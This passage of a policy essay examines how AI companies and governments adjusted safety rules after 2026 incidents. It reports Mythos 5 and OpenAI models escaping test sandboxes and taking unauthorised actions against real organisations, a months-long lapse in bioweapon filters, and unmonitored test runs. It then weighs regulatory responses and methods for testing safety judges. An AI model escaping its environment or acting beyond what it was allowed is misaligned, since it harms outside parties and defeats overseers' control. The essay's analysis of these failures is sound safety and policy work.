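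The UK government's AI Security Institute also changed its practice after a separate test in which it had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, and that the institute no longer allows internet access as standard. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models tested. Together, the counts imply that only one of the 79 runs with other models involved such actions, which suggests a problem with Mythos 5 more than with AI agents in general.

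Keeping a new model away from outside testers after such an incident could reproduce the hot stove effect. Fewer accidents would happen in testing, but the company and the government would also learn less about the model.

Most of what the public knows about the causes of the break-ins comes from Anthropic. METR agreed in September to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's October assessment of the British tests came out alongside an independent report.

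### A missing safeguard and two revised risk ratings

Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Citing Anthropic's August risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

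The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious exchanges. For eleven months, the absence of alerts from these platforms was no evidence of safety, because misuse would not have triggered any. In February, while the filters and logging were still off, Anthropic published a risk report that listed real-time filters, after-the-fact monitoring and access controls among its protections. One faulty setting and poor vetting weakened all three on the same platforms, so a calculation that treated them as independent would have been badly wrong.

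After finding the gap, Anthropic had a model search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search would have caught every case, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 people misused the models. This result is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but it is weaker evidence about a determined attacker who learns of such a gap and takes a job to exploit it, which Anthropic thinks would probably have been possible.

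Anthropic responded by retroactively raising its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also says that finding this gap makes other unknown gaps more likely. This update is rational even though no harm came to light, because the gap revealed a flaw in how the company had checked its safeguards.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". This is perhaps the clearest example of incidents directly changing an AI company's written safety judgment. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A Claude model that reviewed the draft for Anthropic wrote that senior people at the company had argued both for and against the increase.

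A laboratory can reasonably raise a rating while still accepting the arguments for the old one if an incident casts doubt on the assumptions behind those arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to doubt that the new ones have severe hidden misalignment. Newly discovered misconduct by those earlier models makes that experience less reassuring. The size of the change was open to dispute, because on July 30, about two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure. But in the same account, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had behaved worse than it should have.

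### What companies choose to report

In all these cases the company tightened something after a failure, but this may partly reflect which failures companies write about. Suppose companies tighten their standards after half of all failures, and publish detailed accounts of 80% of those failures but only 20% of the rest. Then 80% of published accounts would describe tightening, and three accounts in a row would do so about half the time.

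A few accounts are still enough to show that such misjudgments happen. OpenAI let favourable scores outweigh testers' doubts at least once, and Anthropic's first diagnosis was too generous to its models. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the companies that made them. But they don't show how often such misjudgments happen, or what either company would have done without the failure, since its models were becoming more capable anyway.

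How much outside review helps depends on what the company lets reviewers see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

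### Rules that changed without an incident

Selective reporting is less of a problem with written policies, because outsiders can compare versions whether or not anything went wrong. It is harder to establish why a company revised a policy. A clean record may have made the company more relaxed, competitors may have pressured it, or it may have learned something about the risks.

OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update. The new version dropped persuasion from the risks it covers because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Nothing suggests that this change led to the GPT-4o failure, but it meant that OpenAI's most formal safety process was not designed to catch such problems.

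OpenAI's clean record does not explain the 2025 revision well, because OpenAI attributed that record to the limits of its earlier models and expected to need stronger safeguards soon. A footnote adds that new kinds of risk may call for significant protection against harms that have never occurred.

A clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and competition is the obvious explanation for it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. Even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from rivals' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

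The reasoning behind the clause fits some dangers better than others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 80 attackers a year, but 72 of them would switch to an equally capable, unprotected rival model. The safeguards then prevent only 8 attacks, so relaxing them would do less harm than if there were no such rival. But if OpenAI's own agents escape and damage other companies' systems, a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that harm. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out relaxing safeguards in that case, if the company applies it strictly.

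Rivals can also raise standards. OpenAI notes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel a practice in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Better knowledge probably explains some other changes. For example, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its work.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. Regulation may since have become another influence on the company's decisions. In August 2025, the summary of commitments on Anthropic's website put the policy under its own heading (Anthropic, 2025). By July 2026, the website listed it together with a Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic, 2026).

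The most contentious recent revision changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

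The new wording is defensible because "significant help" is vague, and a shortage of experts may be what stops most groups from building such a weapon. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only the replacement of experts and excludes other ways a model could contribute. For instance, a model that made existing experts much faster might not count.

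Better knowledge could justify the revision, but commercial pressure would also favor it, because models that might have crossed the old threshold fall short of the new one. A clean record is a less convincing explanation, since the same report disclosed the lapse in the biological safeguard. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by rating the same models under both wordings. If the ratings differed, it would have to defend the new threshold on its merits.

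The August report also revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of this ability no longer register improvements, so its assessment relies more on judgment than before. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this risk. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

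## How governments respond to incidents

A company can change its safety rules within a week, but a government usually needs a law or a formal order, which may stay in force for decades. Officials also see less of an incident than the company involved does, so they rely heavily on other people's accounts of it. This can lead them to adopt a rule aimed at the wrong danger. But an incident can also win support for a good rule that had no chance of passing before.

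### How an event becomes a rule

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007, first published in 1999) describes how public alarm can reinforce itself. Through the availability heuristic, talk about a danger makes it seem more likely, which leads to more talk. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and trace it to two motives.

One motive is to learn from others. Suppose several officials, one after another, investigate an AI system that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each investigation is right 70% of the time, and each official hears the earlier conclusions before announcing one. If the first two investigations both find the system dangerous, the third official should call it dangerous even if the third investigation found it safe, because two findings against one still leave a 70% chance of danger. Every later official should reason the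 same way, so twenty officials may agree because of the first two investigations. If the system is actually safe, there was a 9% chance that those two would both be wrong. A minister who counts the twenty opinions as twenty pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even though each official reasoned correctly.

The other motive is protecting their reputation. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may keep quiet to avoid looking weak on pollution. Officials will similarly face blame if they clear an AI model that later causes harm, but if they delay a harmless one, probably only the company will complain.

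Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", people who draw attention to an event to advance a cause, selfish or not. They may be activists, journalists, officials or business people. Those who already have a proposal when an incident occurs have an advantage, because drafting a law takes time and politicians want to act while the public is watching. Attention later fades, as it did among homeowners after floods, but the law stays in force.

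Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are scares they considered exaggerated, including the one over Love Canal, a chemical waste dump in New York State. These examples show that a cascade can produce bad policy, but not how often it does. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

A stronger defence of acting after an incident is that the incident can reveal a gap in the law that nobody had noticed, or supply the political will to fix a problem that experts already knew about. In the second case, as with flood insurance, even an overreaction may improve a policy that was too lax. Whether an incident justified a change is therefore a separate question from whether the new rule is good.

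An incident can justify a rule that addresses its cause, but a rule about AI risk in general needs other evidence as well. A fixed review date helps in both cases because someone then has to reconsider the rule after the alarm has passed.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Japan's other reactors stopped over the following months, and most stayed shut for years. Germany immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022.

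Germany had largely planned its nuclear phase-out before the Fukushima accident. A 2002 law had already provided for a gradual end to nuclear power, and the government had postponed that end only months before the accident. The accident was weaker evidence about German reactors than about Japanese ones, since a tsunami of that kind does not threaten Germany. But it did show, more generally, that one event can disable several backup systems at once.

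After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and utilities burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, and people used less energy. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that this led to more deaths in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014 in cities with 28% of Japan's population, compared with 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation around the plant. The paper concluded that ending nuclear production had probably killed more people than the accident.

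Closing other reactors could not undo the accident at Fukushima, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it prevented from future accidents rather than with those from the accident itself. Prevented deaths are much harder to estimate. The estimate of deaths from the shutdown also covers only the effect of higher prices, so it leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with the accident.

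Germany replaced its lost nuclear power mainly with coal and imported electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) attributes over 70% of this to 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. This is nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with air pollution still accounting for most of it.

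They considered the benefits of the closures, and found that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. If a major accident cost €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 60 to 170 years to pay for themselves. Someone could reach a different answer if they expect far worse damage, object strongly to leaving nuclear waste to later generations, or think the closures sped up investment in wind and solar power.

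The two governments also differed on whether evidence about a particular nuclear plant's condition could allow it to operate. Japan let reactors restart from 2015 if they met new safety standards. Germany set a date for closing its plants, with no test that would let one stay open, and shut the last three in 2023.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people in the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor had triggered an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault and let other 737 MAX aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change.

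That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency still judged the risk acceptable until the software fix was ready, because it expected most pilots to cope. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same system activated, killing 157 people. Many countries grounded the aircraft within two days, and the United States grounded it on March 13 for 20 months.

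The second crash cast serious doubt on the FAA's estimate and on the assumption that pilots would cope, because the estimate made another crash so soon very unlikely. As a rough check, suppose the 15 estimated crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each. About 350 aircraft were in service between the two accidents, which were a little over four months apart. The chance of another crash in that time would have been only a little above 1%, even without the reminder to pilots.

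Grounding the aircraft was a justified response to that discovery, and the weak reaction to the first crash looks more like the mistake. The Lion Air crew's failure to regain control had already put the assumption about pilots in question. The FAA also had an estimate of 15 crashes, which should have alarmed officials. They knew about this level of danger and were prepared to accept it for a few months.

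In December 2020, Congress changed how the FAA certifies aircraft. Manufacturers now have to disclose more about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and the FAA has more control over the company employees who do certification work for it. The law also set up an expert panel to review manufacturers' safety practices. These reforms address causes of the crashes, since Boeing had told regulators and pilots too little about the automatic system.

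In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a fault in manufacturing rather than in the certified design. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day. The agency was still holding the 737 MAX to a stricter standard almost five years after its second fatal crash, although Boeing's damaged reputation may also have made the decision easier.

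### What governments did about AI in 2026

Governments took or proposed several measures on AI in 2026, and only some of them responded to an incident.

| Measure | Apparent reason | What it addresses | Date for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (June 2) | Models' growing ability to hack | AI risk in general | None |
| US export controls on two Claude models (June 12–30) | Fear of misuse by foreign militaries | Neither; it restricted who could use two models | None made public |
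| OpenAI's proposed changes to California's SB 53 (August) | The Hugging Face incident | The cause of an incident | Yearly, under the existing law |
| California's SB 813 (September) | A proposal from early 2025 | AI risk in general | None known |
| New California bills (December 7) | Fear of losing control of more capable AI | AI risk in general | One measure would be temporary |
| European Commission investigations (planned) | Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | The cause of an incident | None known |
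| British proposal for a compact (November 30) | Fear that AI will improve itself | AI risk in general | None known |

### The American measures of June

President Trump signed the executive order seven weeks before OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot have prompted it. PPC Land (2026) connects the order with concern about Anthropic's Mythos model that began in Washington when the model launched in April. The law firm King & Spalding also links the order to growing attention to what the strongest models can do in cyberattacks. At least one Claude model had already broken into an outside system in January, but Anthropic did not find out until August.

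The government was therefore reacting to what models could do rather than to damage they were known to have done. The federal standard loosened and then partly tightened again, and no public AI disaster accounts for either change. According to PPC Land, the executive order resembles a mandatory rule from the Biden years that Trump revoked in January 2025. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

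The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It gives agencies 30 or 60 days to carry out most of its instructions but has no review or expiry date.

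Little in the order would have prevented the July break-in. The government gets early access to a model shortly before its release, but the model mainly responsible was still in internal testing. The order also gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which doesn't help much when nobody told the AI to attack the victim. The order's instructions to strengthen government networks and coordinate the repair of software flaws are more useful, because they protect against AI attacks whatever the cause.

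Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department did require a licence, though under a different legal power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of June 12 that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence. The company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 30, it announced that the department had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

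The reasons for the export controls directive are only partly known. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the government had not published the order, which Anthropic said cited national security. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the US government feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

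The reason for ending the controls is just as unclear. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found no explanation of what changes or assurances had satisfied officials. They may have received information that removed a real concern, or they may have realised that the first order was too broad. The department had allowed access for some trusted partners before lifting the controls, which is consistent with officials narrowing a restriction as they learned more. But without the original reasons, outsiders cannot check whether the evidence changed or officials judged the same evidence differently.

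The German phase-out raises the question of what people used instead during these 18 days. If foreign customers switched to a rival model with weaker safeguards, the controls could have increased some kinds of misuse while reducing others. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the restrictions were not only about Anthropic.

After the July incident, the federal government did not visibly tighten its approach, contrary to the usual account in which an incident leads to public alarm and then to new rules. In late September, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal policy that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The White House had earlier rejected direct oversight of models as overreach that would chill "free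 speech and innovation". A fixed political view of regulation can evidently influence policy more than even a widely reported incident.

Self-regulation relies on companies keeping their promises even when competition gives them a reason to break them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger levels.

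### Closing the gap in California's law

The incident exposed a gap in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But KQED reports that this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but another company could have kept a similar incident secret.

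If a law requires reports only of incidents that injure people, luck determines which incidents are reported. Two models could escape through the same flaw, but if one reached a hospital's equipment and injured patients while the other reached a company's data, regulators would hear only about the first. They would also not hear about most near misses.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These proposals address the cause of the incident more directly than anything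 else on the list, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests from which its models escaped.

The proposed definition may fit that incident too closely. In September, another OpenAI model escaped and sent questions to an outside chatbot, but it did not break into anyone's systems or expose their data. A monitor designed only to meet OpenAI's definition might miss such an escape, even though the model got out through a fault that a more aggressive model could have used to do harm.

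In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that the new duties OpenAI requested would cost smaller rivals more than OpenAI and so protect its lead. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that small companies often could not absorb such costs. However, SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Kimura's objection would be much stronger if California later extended the rules to smaller developers. He accepts that the proposal could both help OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

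SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law each year, taking account of new technology, international standards and the views of interested groups, according to the Governor of California (2025). The legislature does not have to follow the recommendations, but the annual review gives officials an occasion to reconsider the reporting threshold even in a year without an incident.

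SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, predates the summer's incidents. It sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows that the bill dates from February 2025 and that the state Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, pointed to that week's news about the danger from powerful AI systems. The incidents may have helped the bill through its last stages, though it already had broad support.

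The proposal predated the alarm over Hugging Face, but that doesn't make it a bad one. The governor's own expert panel had recommended independent assessment, and legislators had already debated the bill. Outside assessors might have noticed that OpenAI's tests were running without monitors. But since the system is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to use it. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

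California legislators were still responding to fears about AI in December. On December 7, the first day of the new session, they introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes another bill from the same day, by Senator Josh Becker. It would limit the computing power that large developers use to build more capable systems and require these developers to publish monthly figures, open to independent checks, on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers.

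Becker's bill addresses a different danger from the one that occurred in July. A smaller computing budget would not have led OpenAI to turn on its monitors, although a required minimum share for reducing risk might have made them easier to pay for. The case for the bill therefore has to rest mainly on evidence about how quickly AI is improving and whether AI research is becoming automated. The bill partly guards against overreaction by requiring the state's emergency office to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit.

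### Investigations in Brussels and a proposal from London

The European Commission, like Washington, was already concerned about Anthropic's Mythos model before the summer. On June 1, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the model, according to PPC Land. Its questions became more specific after the break-ins. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

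The Commission is asking these questions about the cause of the incidents before it decides on a remedy, which should make it less likely to act on the first widely repeated explanation. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, Europe has much the same gap as California, though an investigation could at least establish where that gap is.

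On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

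Most of this concerns AI risk in general, but a common duty to disclose incidents would also help with the problem that became clear in July. A regulator in one country could learn from an escape in another, and would have a better idea of how often escapes happen. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. But G20 negotiations could easily outlast the public attention that made them possible, and Britain would meanwhile have no law of its own to review.

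## Telling learning from distortion, and keeping a standard steady

OpenAI and Anthropic became stricter after the break-ins of 2026, but the public record does not show how much of the change was learning. The companies could find out more than outsiders, because they control what their reviewers read and can give the same file to several people. They could also adopt procedures that keep a standard from moving without good reason. Each method has a drawback, and most of the evidence for these methods comes from psychology experiments, airport security and forecasting.

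### Four tests of a safety judge

An organisation can start by checking whether an irrelevant incident changes its verdicts. It gives qualified staff borderline safety files from past releases that they have not seen before. Half of these reviewers, chosen at random, first read about an unrelated incident, such as another company's delivery robot knocking over a cyclist. Both groups have the same evidence, so if the group that read about the incident stops more systems, the difference is carry-over.

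The incident used in the test must be irrelevant. Another laboratory's escaped agents would be a poor choice, because the system being judged might have the same weakness, and more caution might then be right. The test also needs many verdicts. In the earlier worked case, moving the line from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of systems stopped from 50% to 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, a company needs about 260 verdicts from each group. AI graders can supply that many in an afternoon, but no release committee is that large. Asking people for a probability of harm instead of a yes or no would reduce the number needed.

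Testing whether luck affects safety judgments requires two versions of one incident. In both, an agent takes control of a server because nobody switched on the monitoring. In one version a power cut stops the agent, and in the other it deletes a hospital's records. Separate groups read the two versions and say what the company should change before its next test. The hospital needs help only in the second version, but the missing monitoring is equally dangerous in both, so the changes to the next test should be the same. If readers of the harmless version ask for fewer or weaker changes, they are showing outcome bias. The harmless version has to make clear that chance stopped the agent, since a safeguard that worked would be evidence of safety.

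A company can use the same idea during a real incident. Investigators often know how an agent got out before they know what it damaged, and the committee could decide on restrictions at that point. If the committee changes them after hearing about the damage, it should write down why.

To find out whether caution fades too soon, a company has to measure the caution and the danger separately. Suppose that just after an incident, the company monitors all its test runs, and a red team gets an agent out of the test environment in 20% of attempts. A year later, the company monitors only 60% of the runs. If the red team now succeeds in 2% of attempts, the relaxation may be reasonable, but if it still succeeds in 20%, the company has relaxed too soon. The company can also compare staff who lived through the incident with those who joined later, which Gallagher could not do with individual homeowners.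 If only the newcomers are relaxed, teaching them about the incident may help more than a stricter rule.

Planted cases are files on systems that somebody already knows to be dangerous or safe, made to look like ordinary ones. They separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the criterion. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of dangerous files that the judge stops, F is the share of safe files that the judge stops, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell-shaped curve. For example, z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1.

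| Planted files | Dangerous ones stopped | Safe ones stopped | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Afterwards, if only the criterion moved | 93% | 31% | 2 |
| Afterwards, if the judge improved | 93% | 7% | 3 |

A company that planted only dangerous files would see 84% rise to 93% in both cases and might infer an improvement that had not happened. It also needs to plant safe files, and many of each kind. With 50 dangerous files in each round, chance alone could make the share stopped differ by about 14 percentage points, so a rise of nine points would be weak evidence of a real change.

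### When a forecast moves too much

Those tests take some organising, but a company that records its forecasts can check for one kind of distortion without running an experiment or knowing what the right forecast was. Suppose a committee member keeps changing their estimate of the probability that a model will cause a serious incident within a year, and ends up no surer than at the start. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that this should rarely happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule.

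The movement of a forecast is the sum of its squared changes. Its uncertainty at any time is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and zero once the answer is certain. For a rational judge, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. If a forecast goes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

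The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A rational judge cannot expect the next forecast to be higher or lower than the current one, since someone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. So p − q is zero on average whatever p is, and therefore so is the left side.

Two tosses of a fair coin show how this works. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

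The table applies the two measures to three possible records of a committee member who starts at 10%.

| Successive forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 10%, 40%, 10% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% | 0.0016 | 0.0704 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 100% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

A rational judge who starts at 10% has an expected movement of at most 0.09, because uncertainty cannot fall below zero. The forecaster in the first row moved 0.36, four times as much. Movement is never negative, so a rational judge can move that much or more at most a quarter of the time; otherwise the average would exceed 0.09. The first record is therefore suspicious but far from conclusive. The third record has even more movement, but an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten, so one record is not enough to tell learning from distortion.

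A critic could make the first record look worse by using a similar argument to show that a rational forecast starting at 10% has at most a 1 in 36 chance of twice climbing to 40% and falling back. But that figure is fair only if the critic named the pattern before seeing the record, since almost any record looks unlikely if the pattern is chosen afterwards. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin give a cut-off that holds for any pattern. A single forecast starting at 10% would have to move by more than 1.64 before one could reject rationality with 95% confidence, which takes 19 swings of 30 percentage points.

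The test is much stronger when it combines many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin add up the movement across all of them and divide by the total fall in uncertainty, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. They found a ratio of about 1.2 among more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. People whose forecasts moved more than other people's on one event tended to show the same pattern on other events, so an AI company might be able to identify which of its evaluators habitually overreact. Prices in a large sports betting market, by contrast, moved about as much as they should once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

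Augenblick and Rabin advise using the averaged test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. If every forecast starts at 10% and runs until the answer is known, a rational committee would need about 33 forecasts to reach that total. The forecasts should also be independent, which would be hard to arrange at an AI company because a break-in like the one in July would shift the forecasts for many models at once.

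The records also have to be in a form the formula can use. That rules out ratings such as "low" and "very low", as well as an expected number of victims, which can change a lot for good reasons when the possible range is large. Each record must also answer the same question. If a committee gives one model a 5% chance of causing an incident and the next model 15%, those are answers to two different questions, and the committee may never have changed its mind about either.

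Beliefs can move too much for two reasons. Some people overreact to new evidence and become too certain. Others give too little weight to earlier evidence, so they change position a lot and stay too uncertain. A committee that forgets its clean record after every incident, and the incident after every quiet month, would be making the second mistake. Beliefs that move too little suggest underreaction or confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

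The second row of the table shows the test's main weakness for detecting normalization of deviance. A committee that relaxes a little at each review shows very little movement, and a rational committee would produce the same record if the danger was likely to become apparent but never did. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single record like this can never be convincing evidence of irrationality, however small the movement. The test is therefore better at detecting sharp swings in a committee's judgment than gradual drift.

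### Thresholds fixed in advance

Fixed thresholds help keep a standard from drifting. If a company decides before testing that it will stop a model that escapes in more than 1% of runs, it cannot quietly choose 2% after seeing the result. A number is also harder to reinterpret unnoticed than a word like "unethical," which participants in a study by Levari and colleagues applied more broadly as unethical proposals became rare.

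The company has to set more than the number. Its rule should also specify how many runs there will be, because a team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get the clean run it wants, as Li and colleagues' patching example showed. The rule should define an escape, name the person who settles doubtful cases, and specify what happens when a model fails.

Even then, applying a standard takes judgment. Baseball umpires showed carry-over even though the strike zone has fixed boundaries, and thresholds for AI are much vaguer. METR had a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a great deal of other internal data, yet the two organizations still disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had written.

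A fixed threshold stays the same even when circumstances change in ways that should move it. If dangerous systems become rare, for example, a committee that keeps its old threshold may stop many safe systems without good reason, unless missing a dangerous system is much worse than stopping a safe one. If the threshold is public, developers can also train models to meet it, and a model may then pass the test without becoming safer. Keeping some of the tests secret reduces this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to check that the company kept its word.

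### Second reviewers who do not know the first verdict

A second review is most useful when the reviewer hasn't seen the first verdict or the outcome of the last release. The experiments on anchoring and outcome bias showed that such information sways judgments, and leaving it out of the file works more reliably than asking the reviewer to ignore it. For AI graders, balancing the order of items and grading ambiguous items one at a time serve the same purpose.

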